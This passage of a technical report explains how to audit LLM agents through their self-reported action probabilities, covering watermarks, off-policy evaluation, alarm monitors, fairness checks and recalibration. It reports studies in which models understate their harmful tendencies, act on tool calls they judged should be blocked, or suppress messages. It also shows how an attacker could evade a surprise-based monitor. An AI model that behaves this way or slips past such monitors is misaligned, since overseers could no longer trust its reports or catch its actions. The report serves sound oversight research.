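### How later watermarks obtain their probabilities

Several watermarks from 2026 still ask the model for a list. *MemMark* requests four candidate answers by default, with a preference weight for each. The weights' average entropy was between 1.14 and 1.26 bits, out of a possible 2, for the three kinds of memory decision. Like AgentMark, it defines distribution preservation relative to the model's stated weights. It reports that memory systems kept 99.6% of their overall score on a question-answering test, but this is an average over two systems: one score rose from 0.314 to 0.326 and the other fell from 0.249 to 0.235.

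Gao and colleagues sample from the elicited list with an "exponential race". Each action gets a random waiting time, and actions with higher listed probabilities get shorter times on average. The action with the shortest time wins, so each action's chance of winning is exactly its listed probability. They prove that the watermark signal from each decision is at least half the decision's entropy, and is zero when the decision is certain. They also say that the watermark provably leaves the agent's distribution unchanged, but they define that distribution as the elicited one.

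An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents*, use the previous few actions to decide which actions to favour next. Their verifier needs the key, the candidate actions and the sequence of choices, but not the lists. The method may change behaviour substantially, because the settings in their appendix raise every probability below 0.2 to 0.2 before applying the bias. In the ticket list, after rescaling, this would lower Search from 0.40 to 0.32 and raise Modify from 0.08 to 0.16, although the agent actually modifies a booking one time in 100. With 20 candidates, an action listed at 0.90 would fall to about 0.19. An, Park and colleagues report that the agents remained as useful as before, but success rates can stay the same even when behaviour changes a lot.

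Ji and colleagues also bias the elicited list, but they group similar tools so that renaming a tool doesn't destroy the watermark. Grouping at least halves the watermark's capacity. The watermarked agent took the top action in its list 72 to 83% of the time on ToolBench.

Rahaman and colleagues construct their distribution from token probabilities instead of eliciting it, and they let the watermark shift it by up to 0.4 nats of KL divergence per step. This limit is generous, since switching from the agent's own choices to its elicited list in the ticket example is a change of 0.30 nats. They do not claim that the marked agent performs as well as the unmarked one.

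The watermark in *LoRo-Mark* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use probabilities. The owner sends the agent a test request with a secret code hidden in ordinary details such as a date or a budget. Software around the model checks for the code before the model runs, and only a valid code switches the watermark on. The key and the identifier then determine which candidate action the agent takes at each step, however unlikely the agent would have been to choose it. Ordinary customers get the original agent, so P* is unchanged for them.

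| Watermark | Source of the probabilities | What happens to them | Does the verifier need them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Elicited list | Preserved | Yes |
| *MemMark* | Elicited weights for candidate answers | Preserved | Yes |
| Gao and colleagues | Elicited list | Preserved | No |
| An and colleagues | Elicited list | Raised to a minimum, then biased | No |
| Ji and colleagues | Elicited list | Biased | No |
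| Rahaman and colleagues | Token probabilities of each action's text | Biased within a limit | Yes |
| Zou and colleagues | None | Ordinary runs unaffected | No |

Zou and colleagues' approach poses the least risk to the agent's behaviour, but it has a narrower use. It can show that a service is running the owner's agent today, but not that the agent produced a particular log last month, because ordinary runs carry no mark. The test runs are also useless for estimating P*, so an auditor who counts choices should leave them out.

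## How errors in the list distort audit figures

Audits usually report a figure calculated from an agent's probabilities, such as an expected cost or the chance of a harmful action. The same error in a list can change one figure very little and make another wrong by a factor of eight. The total variation distance between the ticket agent's list and its true distribution is 0.30, and we can work out most of the consequences with elementary probability.

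### Averages and rare actions

Suppose an auditor gives each action a score f(a), such as its cost, and averages the scores using the list. The list in effect moves probability from the actions it understates to those it overstates. As with success rates, the total variation distance (TV) therefore limits the error, here multiplied by the range of the scores:

$$\left|\sum_a P(a)f(a)-\sum_a P^*(a)f(a)\right|\le \mathrm{TV}(P,P^*)\,(f_{\max}-f_{\min})$$

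With invented harm scores of 0 for Search, 20 for Check-in, 50 for Book, 80 for Modify and 100 for Pay, the average harm is 36.3 under the list and 17.4 under the true distribution. The error of 18.9 is within the limit of 30, but the list still makes the agent look about twice as harmful as it is.

The limit is much less useful for rare actions. The list gives Modify a probability of 8%, but the agent chooses it 1% of the time. Over 20 independent steps with the same probabilities, the chance of at least one modification is 1 − 0.92²⁰ = 81% using the listed probability and 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18% using the actual one. An owner who trusted the list might withhold a fairly safe agent.

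The list can also understate a probability. If it gives Modify 1% but the agent modifies 8% of the time, the auditor expects a modification in 18% of 20-step runs, but one occurs in 81%. If the rest of the list is nearly right, the total variation distance can be as low as 0.07, only slightly more than the 0.05 that a perfect list would show against 120 runs. An even smaller distance can hide a serious hazard. If the list gives an action 0.1% and its true probability is 1%, the distance may be only 0.009, but over a million steps the agent takes that action about 10,000 times instead of the expected 1,000.

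For this reason it helps to compare odds as well as percentage points. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) argues for using odds to measure how a change in an agent's surroundings affects its misbehaviour, because a rise from 1% to 5% is much more significant than one from 50% to 54%, although both are four points. The same reasoning applies to errors in a list. The ticket list's largest error in percentage points is on Search (30 points, against 7 for Modify), but its largest error in odds is on Modify (a factor of 8.6, against 3.5 for Search).

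The 20-step figures also depend on each option having the same probability at every step. Modify's 1% could be an average in which the agent modifies at 20% of steps in one conversation out of 20 and never in the others. Only about 5% of 20-step runs would then include a modification, instead of 18%.

Kirchhof and colleagues' results suggest that lists overstate the probability of rare actions, but other evidence suggests that they understate the probability of harmful ones. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving in to pushback or misusing a tool, and compared the answers with measured rates. The models' estimates for harmful behaviour were 19 percentage points too low on average, and 42 points too low on PropensityBench, which tests agents' readiness to misuse tools under pressure. These were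 rates across many situations, so the bias in a list for a single step may differ, but an auditor looking for hazards should worry more about understated probabilities than overstated ones.

### Long runs

Small errors at each step can add up over a whole run. Suppose an auditor simulates 20-step runs by drawing each action from the lists, and every list is within 0.02 of the true distribution. As long as a simulated run and a real run have the same history, they can be matched so that they take the same next action with a probability of at least 0.98. They therefore stay identical to the end with a probability of at least 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67, and the simulated probability of any event in the run is off by at most 0.33. If every list were as far from the true distribution as the ticket list, at a distance of 0.30, this limit would reach 0.97 after ten steps and rule out almost no errors.

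A wrong action also changes the situation the agent faces next. Suppose each step scores between 0 and 1. If an error affected only its own step, the total over 20 steps would be off by at most 0.4. But every later step can also differ once the two runs diverge, which raises the maximum error in the total to 3.7.

These limits describe the worst case. If the ticket agent searches twice instead of once and then books the same seat, the extra search doesn't change the outcome. But an agent whose actions are drawn from the list may check in without having paid and get an error message that the original agent rarely sees. Lists that an auditor checked only in ordinary situations could be much less accurate after such an error.

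### Reweighting a log

Judging one agent from another agent's log, as Li and colleagues do, is called off-policy evaluation. Let π be the agent under judgment and r the result of each logged step, such as 1 if the customer ends up with a ticket. The standard method weights each result by the ratio of the two agents' probabilities:

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{P(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

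The estimate is right on average if the denominator is P*, the logged agent's true probability of the action. If the auditor instead uses P, the probability from an elicited list, each action's expected contribution is multiplied by P*/P.

| Action | True probability | Listed probability | Contribution, as a share of the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.70 | 0.40 | 175% |
| Book | 0.20 | 0.25 | 80% |
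| Pay | 0.06 | 0.15 | 40% |
| Check-in | 0.03 | 0.12 | 25% |
| Modify | 0.01 | 0.08 | 12.5% |

Modify contributes only an eighth of what it should to the estimate. Suppose searching leads to a ticket 60% of the time and modifying does 90% of the time. The estimated success rate is then 11% instead of 90% for a new agent that always modifies, and 105% instead of 60% for one that always searches, so the auditor would rank the worse agent first.

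In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) give the general formula, in which the error for each action is its average result times 1 − p/p̂, where p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate. For Modify, the error is 0.9 × 0.875, or 79 points. They favour reweighting partly because the person analysing a log usually understands well how the old system chose. That assumption is reasonable for a website that assigns advertisements by a known rule, but not for an agent behind a closed interface.

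An auditor who gets an estimate of 105% can at least tell that something is wrong, and an average weight far from 1 is another sign of error. But neither sign is reliable. For a new agent that splits its choices evenly between searching and modifying, the average weight is 0.94, which is close to 1, yet the estimated success rate is 58% and the true rate is 75%. Dividing by the average weight, a common refinement, raises the estimate only to 62%, because searches still receive 93% of the total weight.

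Overstated probabilities can also make an estimate look more reliable than it is. Analysts often cap large weights because a few can dominate the result, and they treat frequent capping as a sign that the log has too little relevant data. For an agent that always modifies, the correct weight on each logged modification is 100. Using the listed probability reduces it to 12.5, so a cap of 50 would never apply and the auditor would not see that the estimate rests on one step in a hundred.

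Dudík and colleagues reduce this bias by combining the log with a model that predicts the result of each action. The bias is then the model's prediction error multiplied by 1 − p/p̂, where p is the action's true probability and p̂ is the probability in the list. If the predictions are off by 5 points for Modify, the bias falls from 79 points to about 4. However, the combined method can also enlarge the prediction error. In the reversed case, where the true probability is 8% and the list gives 1%, the factor is −7, so a 5-point prediction error becomes a 35-point bias. For an agent that always takes a given action, the combined method is more biased than the prediction model alone whenever the list gives that action less than half its true probability.

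If the list gives zero probability to an action the agent took, that action's weight is infinite. The opposite error, a positive probability for an action the agent never takes, is harder to notice. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) shows that reweighting is unbiased if the logged system could take every action that the new one takes. If the ticket agent never issues refunds but lists them at 5%, the auditor will think the log covers refunds. It contains none, so refunds contribute nothing to the estimate, however much harm they would do.

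The weights for the individual steps of a run multiply, so if every listed probability along a 20-step path is 10% too low, the combined weight is 8.2 times too large. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) shows that the bias grows at most exponentially with the number of steps, and constructs a case in which it grows that fast.

Recent methods for language models tend to avoid these probability ratios. *OTROPE* (2026) matches answers from the old and new models without them, since they become unstable for long answers. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) treats the logged agent's probabilities as unknown and simulates the new agent's runs.

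Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, reweighted the log of a language-model health coach that could search the web, run code or send email. They had to reconstruct the coach's probabilities by fitting a statistical model to the log. The average calibration error was 0.05 for the style of reply but 0.157 for the choice of tool. Always using a tool scored highest on their weighted total, but lower than never using one on both components they report separately. With seven users and errors of that size in the tool probabilities, the ranking is very uncertain.

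Even so, fitting probabilities to the log has an advantage over asking the agent for them. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that probabilities estimated from the same log often give a more accurate result than the true ones. Suppose that in 1,000 replays of the ticket step, the agent chooses Modify 14 times by chance, when 10 were expected. Dividing by the true probability of 0.010 overweights Modify by 40%, which dividing by the observed 0.014 corrects. Using an elicited list can't correct this error because the list doesn't depend on what happened in the log.

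Fitted probabilities still have to be accurate. In tests that included a medical dataset, Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, found that the accuracy of the evaluation depended strongly on how well calibrated the estimated probabilities were, and that a simple method based on similar past cases beat neural networks. In *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), calibrating the weights reduced the average error in estimated performance from 2.99 to 0.71 on a set of control tasks. Neither paper tested language-model agents.

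The size or direction of the error changes in two situations. If a program drew the logged actions from the lists, the listed probabilities are the right ones to divide by. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) calls this "perfect logging". In Li and colleagues' method for auditing a new agent, an elicited list would describe the new agent, so its probabilities would go in the numerator. Modify's contribution would then be eight times too large instead of eight times too small.

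### Surprise alarms

A monitor can use the list to raise an alarm for possible tampering or malfunction when the agent takes an action with a very low listed probability. A false zero makes an ordinary action look impossible. If the ticket agent rounds the probability of Modify down to 0, about 18% of 20-step runs will trigger a false alarm. A company that serves a thousand such customers would have roughly 180 false alarms to investigate, and would probably soon start ignoring them.

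A list that is too spread out has the opposite effect. Suppose the monitor averages the log score over many steps and raises an alarm if the average exceeds the value predicted from the list. For the ticket list, the predicted average is 1.45 nats, but the agent's real choices average only 1.12. If an attacker then raises the share of modifications from 1% to 10%, with searches falling by the same amount, the average rises to 1.27, which is still below 1.45, so the monitor raises no alarm. If the monitor used the true distribution, the same attack would raise the average from 0.89 to 1.27, which it could detect in a long enough log.

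An alarm that monitors token probabilities instead of written lists can still go off when the agent's action hasn't changed. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* added a statement to each prompt that pointed to a wrong action, labelled as either trusted or untrusted. The statement lowered the correct choice's log-odds score by 2.08 when labelled trusted and by 1.10 when labelled untrusted. But switching the label changed the agent's choice in only 5.4% of cases, so an alarm triggered by large score changes could often go off when the choice stayed the same.

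### Comparing groups and versions

Comparisons seem safer than absolute figures because errors can cancel. Let e_A and e_B be the errors in the listed probability of some action, such as approving a loan, for groups A and B. Then

$$P_A-P_B=(P^*_A-P^*_B)+(e_A-e_B)$$

If the errors in two probabilities are equal, the difference between them is still right, but their ratio can be wrong. Suppose an agent approves 30% of one group and 20% of another, and its lists overstate both by 30 points. The difference is still 10 points, but the ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.83. A common American test for discrimination in hiring flags ratios below 0.80, so an audit that applied it to the lists would miss the disparity.

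If the errors in an agent's listed probabilities differ between applicants, they can hide a difference in treatment or create the appearance of one. An agent that always takes its top option might list approval at 0.51 for one applicant and 0.49 for another who differs only in name. The listed probabilities differ by two points, but the agent always approves the first applicant and rejects the second. If it listed 0.90 and 0.60 instead, the gap would be 30 points, although the agent would approve both every time.

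Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, call the first of these patterns masking. They predicted that near-equal probabilities of "yes" could coexist with unequal decisions, but did not find this in the form they expected. In 7,909 decisions by four models, the reliable group differences were small, between 0.16 and 0.31 of the call-to-call standard deviation, and names suggesting white men scored lowest.

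They also found a mistake in their earlier draft that auditors of lists could make just as easily. They had compared the spread across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs, got a ratio of about 2.4, and interpreted it as a substantial disparity. But the gap between the highest and lowest of six random numbers is on average 2.25 times the gap between two. An auditor who elicits lists for six groups should compare the spread among them with the spread among six repeated lists for the same group.

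*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether the form of the question changes an audit's verdict. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal when they sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, using ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests.

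A side experiment with reworded instructions seemed to show a gap of −0.32 rating points for Black applicants. But the two groups had different applications, and the gap shrank to −0.01 when the researchers compared the same applications. An auditor who elicits lists for each group can make the same error, even if the lists are perfect.

Neither of these audits asked the models how likely they were to approve each applicant, so neither tests whether written probabilities and decisions agree. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) comes closer, because it compares decisions with the models' written reasoning. Five of seven models favoured female candidates in hiring without mentioning gender as a reason. The effects were 3 to 5%, so an error of that size in the list for one group could erase or double them.

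The evidence of conflicting verdicts is clearer for unsafe actions. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models the same scenario in two forms, once as a question about whether to allow or block a tool call and once as a choice among tool calls. In some cases the models correctly judged that a call should be blocked but still preferred to make it. The researchers measured preference by average log-probability per token, which is not the same as how often the agent would act. Still, an audit of the judgments would have passed models that fail on the preference measure. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) reports a similar gap across different agents.

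Errors in the list can make an audit rank models or versions in the wrong order. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025), 24 models rated their own altruism on a questionnaire and then chose between selfish and generous options.

| Model | Self-rated altruism | Generous choices |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 89% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 62% |
| Average of 24 models | 77.5% | 65.6% |

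Grok's self-rating for altruism is much higher than Llama's, but Llama chose the generous option more often. Subtracting the average gap of 11.9 points from both self-ratings would not correct this, because the two models err in opposite directions, and Grok would still be far ahead. (The self-ratings are scores on an attitude scale, so they are not probabilities that a model should match exactly.) *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) similarly warns that automatic graders can invert rankings when their bias differs between the systems they grade.

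Matching reports can be just as misleading. If two versions of an agent both describe how assistants generally behave, their lists will match even if their behaviour differs, and the auditor may conclude that an update changed nothing. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models that had seen the exact test items predicted their own behaviour only slightly better than that of other models, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.25. Yet on evaluations of whether agents follow a company's policies, up to 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. Training a model on records of its own behaviour didn't solve the problem, because the training also changed that behaviour, so the model's reports partly described how it had behaved before.

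### The mix of situations

Even a perfect list gives the probabilities for only one situation, so an audit's overall rate depends on which situations the auditor includes. For example, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how often 23 models did something people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message, in eleven simulated workplaces. GPT-5 did so in 678 of 7,557 runs, or 9%. All 678 came from one environment, in which an AI security analyst compiles a review and may fail to flag a wrong automated decision. GPT-5's rate in that environment was 30%.

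GPT-5's average would be 2.7% if all eleven environments counted equally. The 9% is higher because the researchers ran that environment most often, under a plan to spend their budget where it would reduce uncertainty most. They note that confusion about the task may explain some of the failures there.

The weighting can reverse a comparison. Claude Opus 4.5 misbehaved in 6.4% of all its runs and GPT-5.2 in 3.9%, but with equal weights the figures are 1.8% and 2.5%. Järviniemi and colleagues reweight the data for their analysis and don't rank models by these totals. They warn that differences between models are particularly hard to interpret.

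Within each environment, they also oversampled conditions that might provoke misbehaviour. Where the design allowed it, three-quarters of runs included a conflict between the AI's goals and people's, and only 15% included an instruction to avoid unwanted or misaligned actions. They had first revised the environments until misbehaviour appeared, because the early versions typically produced none. They say there is "no canonical choice of a sampling distribution", since even a uniform distribution depends on which options they included. They therefore mainly report how much each condition changes the odds of misbehaviour, which depends less on the mix of conditions.

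In *AURA-Eval* (2026), frontier models acted unsafely in 26.8 to 40.0% of tasks that they could not complete safely as requested, but in only 5.4 to 7.4% of tasks with a safe route. A model with rates of 30% and 6% would have an overall rate of 18% if half of the tasks lacked a safe route, and 8.4% if one in ten did. If the auditor reports the two rates separately, an owner who knows the mix of tasks in actual use can calculate the overall rate for that mix.

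## Correcting the list and recording it

An auditor can sometimes correct an inaccurate list instead of discarding it. Rescaling the probabilities takes the least effort, since it requires only a log of past lists and actions. Adding a few reruns requires new calls to the model in each situation. Training the model to write better lists takes the most effort and requires the ability to fine-tune it. Most of the evidence comes from work on confidence in answers or on descriptions of people, so it is only weak evidence of how well these corrections would work for an agent's own choices.

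### Rescaling the probabilities

Temperature scaling sharpens or flattens a whole list with a single number, T:

$$P_T(a)=\frac{P(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b P(b)^{1/T}}$$

The list gets sharper when T is below 1 and flatter when it is above 1. With T = 0.39, the ticket list becomes 0.69, 0.21, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, which is almost the true distribution. The method works unusually well in this example because the list already had the actions in the right order and was only too flat.

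Calibration software usually expects logits, the raw scores behind a model's probabilities. It divides them by T and applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and then divides by the total. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, showed what goes wrong if someone feeds in written probabilities instead. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so e raised to that power lies between 1 and 2.72. At T = 1, every one of K candidates therefore ends up between

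$$\frac{1}{K-1+e}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{e}{K-1+e}$$

For five candidates, that is between 0.15 and 0.40. The ticket list comes out as 0.24, 0.21, 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18, which is nearly an even split.

Fitting T afterwards only partly corrects this. On film reviews, the written probabilities were overconfident and needed flattening, but the fitted T was 0.31, which normally means sharpening. The distortion is greatest for rare actions, because softmax turns equal differences into equal ratios. At T = 0.12, entries of 0.01 and 0.001 come out within 8% of each other, although the first was ten times the second.

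The remedy is to take the logarithm of each written probability and treat it as an estimated logit before dividing by T and applying softmax. This gives the formula at the start of this discussion. Wang and colleagues considered the logarithms an approximation, since many sets of logits produce the same probabilities. But Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the real logits would give exactly the same rescaled probabilities.

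Wang and colleagues tested the remedy on three models and three labelling tasks, with two sampling temperatures for each. The calibration error fell in all 18 cases, in one from 16.9% to 4.9%. The log score got worse in two cases, so a lower calibration error doesn't guarantee a better list. The best T also varied a lot. For Claude 3 it was 0.64 for film reviews and 1.67 for sorting voice commands into 60 types, so a correction fitted on one task would have made the other worse. All these results are about whether the model's labels were correct. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) later applied the same remedy to a single stated confidence.

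*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) shows that using a single T can make calibration worse. The paper's model computes a probability for each option that the caller supplies. Its confidence was 22 points too high on questions with 12 options and 5 points too high on those with three to five. Using one T for all questions raised the overall calibration error from 0.073 to 0.173. Using a separate T for each group of questions lowered the average error across groups from 0.143 to 0.073, or to 0.089 with only ten labelled examples per group.

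The separate temperatures did not always carry over to new data. They helped 31 of 33 versions of the model when the test questions came from the same datasets as the fit, but only 21 when the questions came from a dataset left out of the fit. Someone auditing an agent should probably fit a separate T for each kind of step, and refit when the tasks change.

To fit T for an agent, the auditor chooses the value that gives the lowest average log score over logged steps. The agent itself must have chosen the actions in those steps. If a program drew them from the lists, the best T is about 1, even if the lists describe the original agent badly.

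Mattei and Loureiro prove that there is nearly always a single best T. The main exception is a log in which the agent always took the top action in its list. The fit then pushes T towards zero, which puts all the probability on that action. This can easily happen by chance, since an agent that takes its top action 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of doing so in all of 20 steps. To guard against this, they suggest forbidding any T below 1. That suits overconfident classifiers, but it would rule out sharpening agents' lists, which often seems necessary. Their other suggestion, a little smoothing, looks more suitable.

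No choice of T can change the order of the actions, raise an entry of zero, or separate two equal entries. If an agent writes 0.50 and 0.50 in every situation, rescaling leaves the list unchanged. Asking for two decimal places reduces ties. Wang and colleagues found that models mostly wrote multiples of 0.1 unless the prompt asked for more precision.

A regression can correct more than the overall spread. Kambhatla and colleagues fitted a function that maps the numbers in a model's list to the shares of people who gave each survey answer. This improved the match with the survey in 94.8% of settings, by 16.3% on average, and as few as one to ten example distributions could be enough. But because the function was fitted to human opinions, the corrected list may describe the model's own choices less accurately.

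Some of the improvement may not depend on the lists. In one of the three surveys, nine of the 15 main combinations of model and method without demographic prompts ended with the same score, 80.3. They would all get the same score if the regression did not use the model's numbers and gave every answer an equal share. An auditor who fits a regression to an agent's choices should check that it beats one fitted without the lists.

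### Adding a few reruns

If the auditor can rerun the situation, the simplest way to use the list is to treat it as m earlier observations and add the real ones:

$$\hat P(a)=\frac{m\,P(a)+n_a}{m+n}$$

Here n is the number of reruns and n_a is the number in which the agent took action a. Suppose 100 reruns of the ticket step include 70 searches and one modification. With m = 10, the estimates are (4 + 70)/110 = 0.673 for Search and (0.8 + 1)/110 = 0.016 for Modify.

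The list can help with actions that the reruns miss. About 37% of the time, 100 reruns would include no modifications at all, and the estimate would then be 0.007 instead of zero. (If the list also gave Modify zero, the estimate would stay at zero.)

However, a poor list makes the estimate worse if m is too large. The table uses the same 100 reruns for both estimates. Its last two columns give the average squared error over many possible samples, compared with the error from using the counts alone.

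| Weight of the list (m) | Search | Modify | Error with 10 reruns | Error with 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (counts alone) | 0.700 | 0.010 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.688 | 0.013 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.673 | 0.016 | 0.86 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.550 | 0.045 | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.427 | 0.074 | 2.4 | 20 |

The best weight depends on how noisy the agent's choices are and how wrong the list is:

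$$m^*=\frac{1-\sum_a P^*(a)^2}{\sum_a\big(P(a)-P^*(a)\big)^2}$$

For the ticket list this is 0.465/0.114, or about 4. With that weight, the average squared error is the same as if the auditor had ignored the list and done four more reruns. That helps an auditor who can do only ten reruns, but it hardly matters to one who has already done 100. With 100 reruns, even m = 10 gives a slightly larger error than ignoring the list.

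The auditor can't calculate the best weight directly, because it depends on P*. The auditor could instead rerun a sample of situations many times, try several values of m, and keep the one that best predicts reruns held back from the estimate. A larger m will usually be better for lists that rescaling has already improved.

The error is most dangerous when the list understates the probability of a harmful action. Suppose the list gives Modify 1%, but the agent modified the booking in 8 of 100 reruns. With m = 1,000, the auditor would report 1.6%. Reporting the raw counts as well therefore seems wise for actions that could do serious harm.

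### Training the model to write better lists

Reinforcement learning can make a model's written distributions much more accurate, but the target is often human judgment. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write probabilities for the possible labels of a text, rewarding it for matching the shares of human annotators who chose each label. On a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 annotations per example, training reduced the average Jensen-Shannon distance from the annotators from 0.375 to 0.181. They emphasise the comparison with a model trained on majority labels, which scored 0.477, but that training had made the distributions worse than the untrained model's.

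The same method could use an agent's rerun counts as the target, but the reward would need to change. Wu and colleagues multiply the reward by a measure of how much the annotators disagree. If an agent always takes the same action in a situation, that measure is zero, so every list earns the same reward and the model learns nothing from the example. Yet models seem especially prone to listing too much variety in those situations.

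Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, come closer to training a model to predict its own choice frequencies. They first taught Llama 3.1 8B to write sequences of coin flips, with a different share of heads for each of 100 named coins. For half the coins, the model never saw the probability itself. They then asked it for the probability of heads and rewarded each answer p by how well it predicted a sequence the model had written:

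$$\text{reward}=\frac{h\ln p+t\ln(1-p)}{h+t}$$

where h and t are the numbers of heads and tails. This is the log score with its sign reversed.

Some of what the model learned in this training carried over to new coins. On ten coins it had not been trained on, the R² between its stated probabilities and its own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than stating the same average for every coin. But the flips were random sequences written on request, which are far simpler than an agent's choices among tools. Pres and colleagues also expect the method to miss rare behaviours, since the model is rewarded only for predicting what appears in the training samples.

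Training of this kind can also change the model's choices. To limit this, Pres and colleagues saved samples of the model's flips beforehand and penalised the model when those samples became less likely. In a second experiment, they trained the model to describe when it refuses requests, with a similar restraint on its behaviour. It became much better at predicting its refusals, but also somewhat less likely to comply with harmful requests, even though only the descriptions were rewarded. When they instead trained the behaviour to match the descriptions, compliance with harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, and refusals of harmless ones rose from 1% to 10%. These changes may improve the model, but an auditor who set out to describe its original behaviour would now be describing a different model.

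The effect can be large. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on questions such as "Out of 100 questions like these, in how many would you answer Yes?", using each model's measured rate as the correct answer. They then tested a related quantity: how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when endorsing it means saying yes than when it means saying no.

| Model | Correlation with own behaviour, before | Correlation with new behaviour, after | Correlation with old behaviour, after | Change in behaviour (points) |
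|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 |

All four models became better at predicting their own behaviour, but Llama's behaviour shifted by 27 percentage points in the process. Only Qwen's predictions clearly fit its old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

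The form of the training question matters too. Blandfort and Pawar also trained models to predict a feature of their next reply to one prompt, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy on new prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its descriptions of its general tendencies did not improve. This is mildly encouraging for lists, because each list also concerns a single situation. But a model could score well by always naming the most likely reply, even if its estimate of that reply's probability was wrong.

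Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, found less sign of drift. They sampled a model's answers to each question several times, counted how often the most common one appeared, and converted that share into a confidence target based on accuracy. Training GPT-4.1 mini on these targets cut its calibration error on school mathematics from 0.75 to 0.04, and its accuracy across the test sets changed by only about one percentage point. But individual answers can change without changing overall accuracy, just as individual choices can change without changing the success rate. Adapting the method to action lists would also mean skipping the conversion to accuracy, because a list includes wrong choices too.

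*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) studied decisions instead of factual answers. Training models to report how much weight they gave each attribute of the options made their reports more accurate, and some of the improvement carried over to other decisions. These weights are not choice probabilities, though, and an agent could report them accurately without knowing how often its choices deviate from them.

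An owner can avoid the drift by fine-tuning a separate copy of the model that only writes lists, with the deployed agent's reruns as the target. This leaves the agent's own weights unchanged. A different model could also write the lists. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's comparisons, a model that read a record of another model's past behaviour predicted the other model's behaviour better than that model itself did from the same record (correlations of 0.28 and 0.19). The reruns are the main expense. Running 1,000 situations 120 times each takes 120,000 calls, and the owner would need new reruns after any substantial change to the agent.

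### The audit record

A probability list is hard to interpret later unless the auditor also records how it was obtained. Khan and Misri's model returns two numbers with "confidence" in their names, and on the same questions one averages 0.72 and the other 0.47. It also stores a temperature of 0.10 for questions with many options, but the software silently raises this to 0.50 before using it. An auditor who saved only "confidence" and the stored temperature could not reconstruct what the system did.

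The record below is for step 7 of the ticket purchase. All the details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Situation | Step 7, after Search and Book; full text sent to the model saved, including instructions and tool descriptions |
| Candidates, in the order shown | Search, Book, Pay, Check-in, Modify; the same order in every call |
| Model and settings | ticket-model-2026-11-03; reasoning on; temperature 1; all tokens allowed |
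| Request for the list | "If this conversation were rerun 100 times from here, how often would you take each action next?" |
| Where the request was made | In a copy of the conversation, with fresh reasoning |
| Raw reply | Search 40, Book 25, Pay 15, Check-in 12, Modify 8 |
| Normalised list | 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12, 0.08 (raw total 100; no other correction) |
| Action taken | Search |
| Who drew the action | The agent, without seeing the list |
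| Reruns | 100 new conversations on 2 December 2026, without the request for a list; no invalid replies |
| Rerun counts | Search 70, Book 19, Pay 7, Check-in 3, Modify 1 |
| Total variation distance | 0.30, with a 95% interval of about 0.21 to 0.39 |
| Distance expected from a perfect list | About 0.05 |

The interval is easy to calculate here because Search is the only action the list understates. The distance is therefore the observed share of searches minus 0.40, and it has the same margin of error as that share, about nine points. When the list understates several actions, the auditor can redraw 100 runs at random from the observed ones, recalculate the distance, repeat this a few thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the results. The last row shows how large a distance sampling noise alone would produce.

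If a program drew the action, the record also needs the random number or the key that produced it. If the auditor elicited several lists, the record should include each one, since an average hides how much they differed. It should also include the value of T and the steps used to fit it if the auditor rescaled the list, and the weight m if the auditor combined the list with the reruns.

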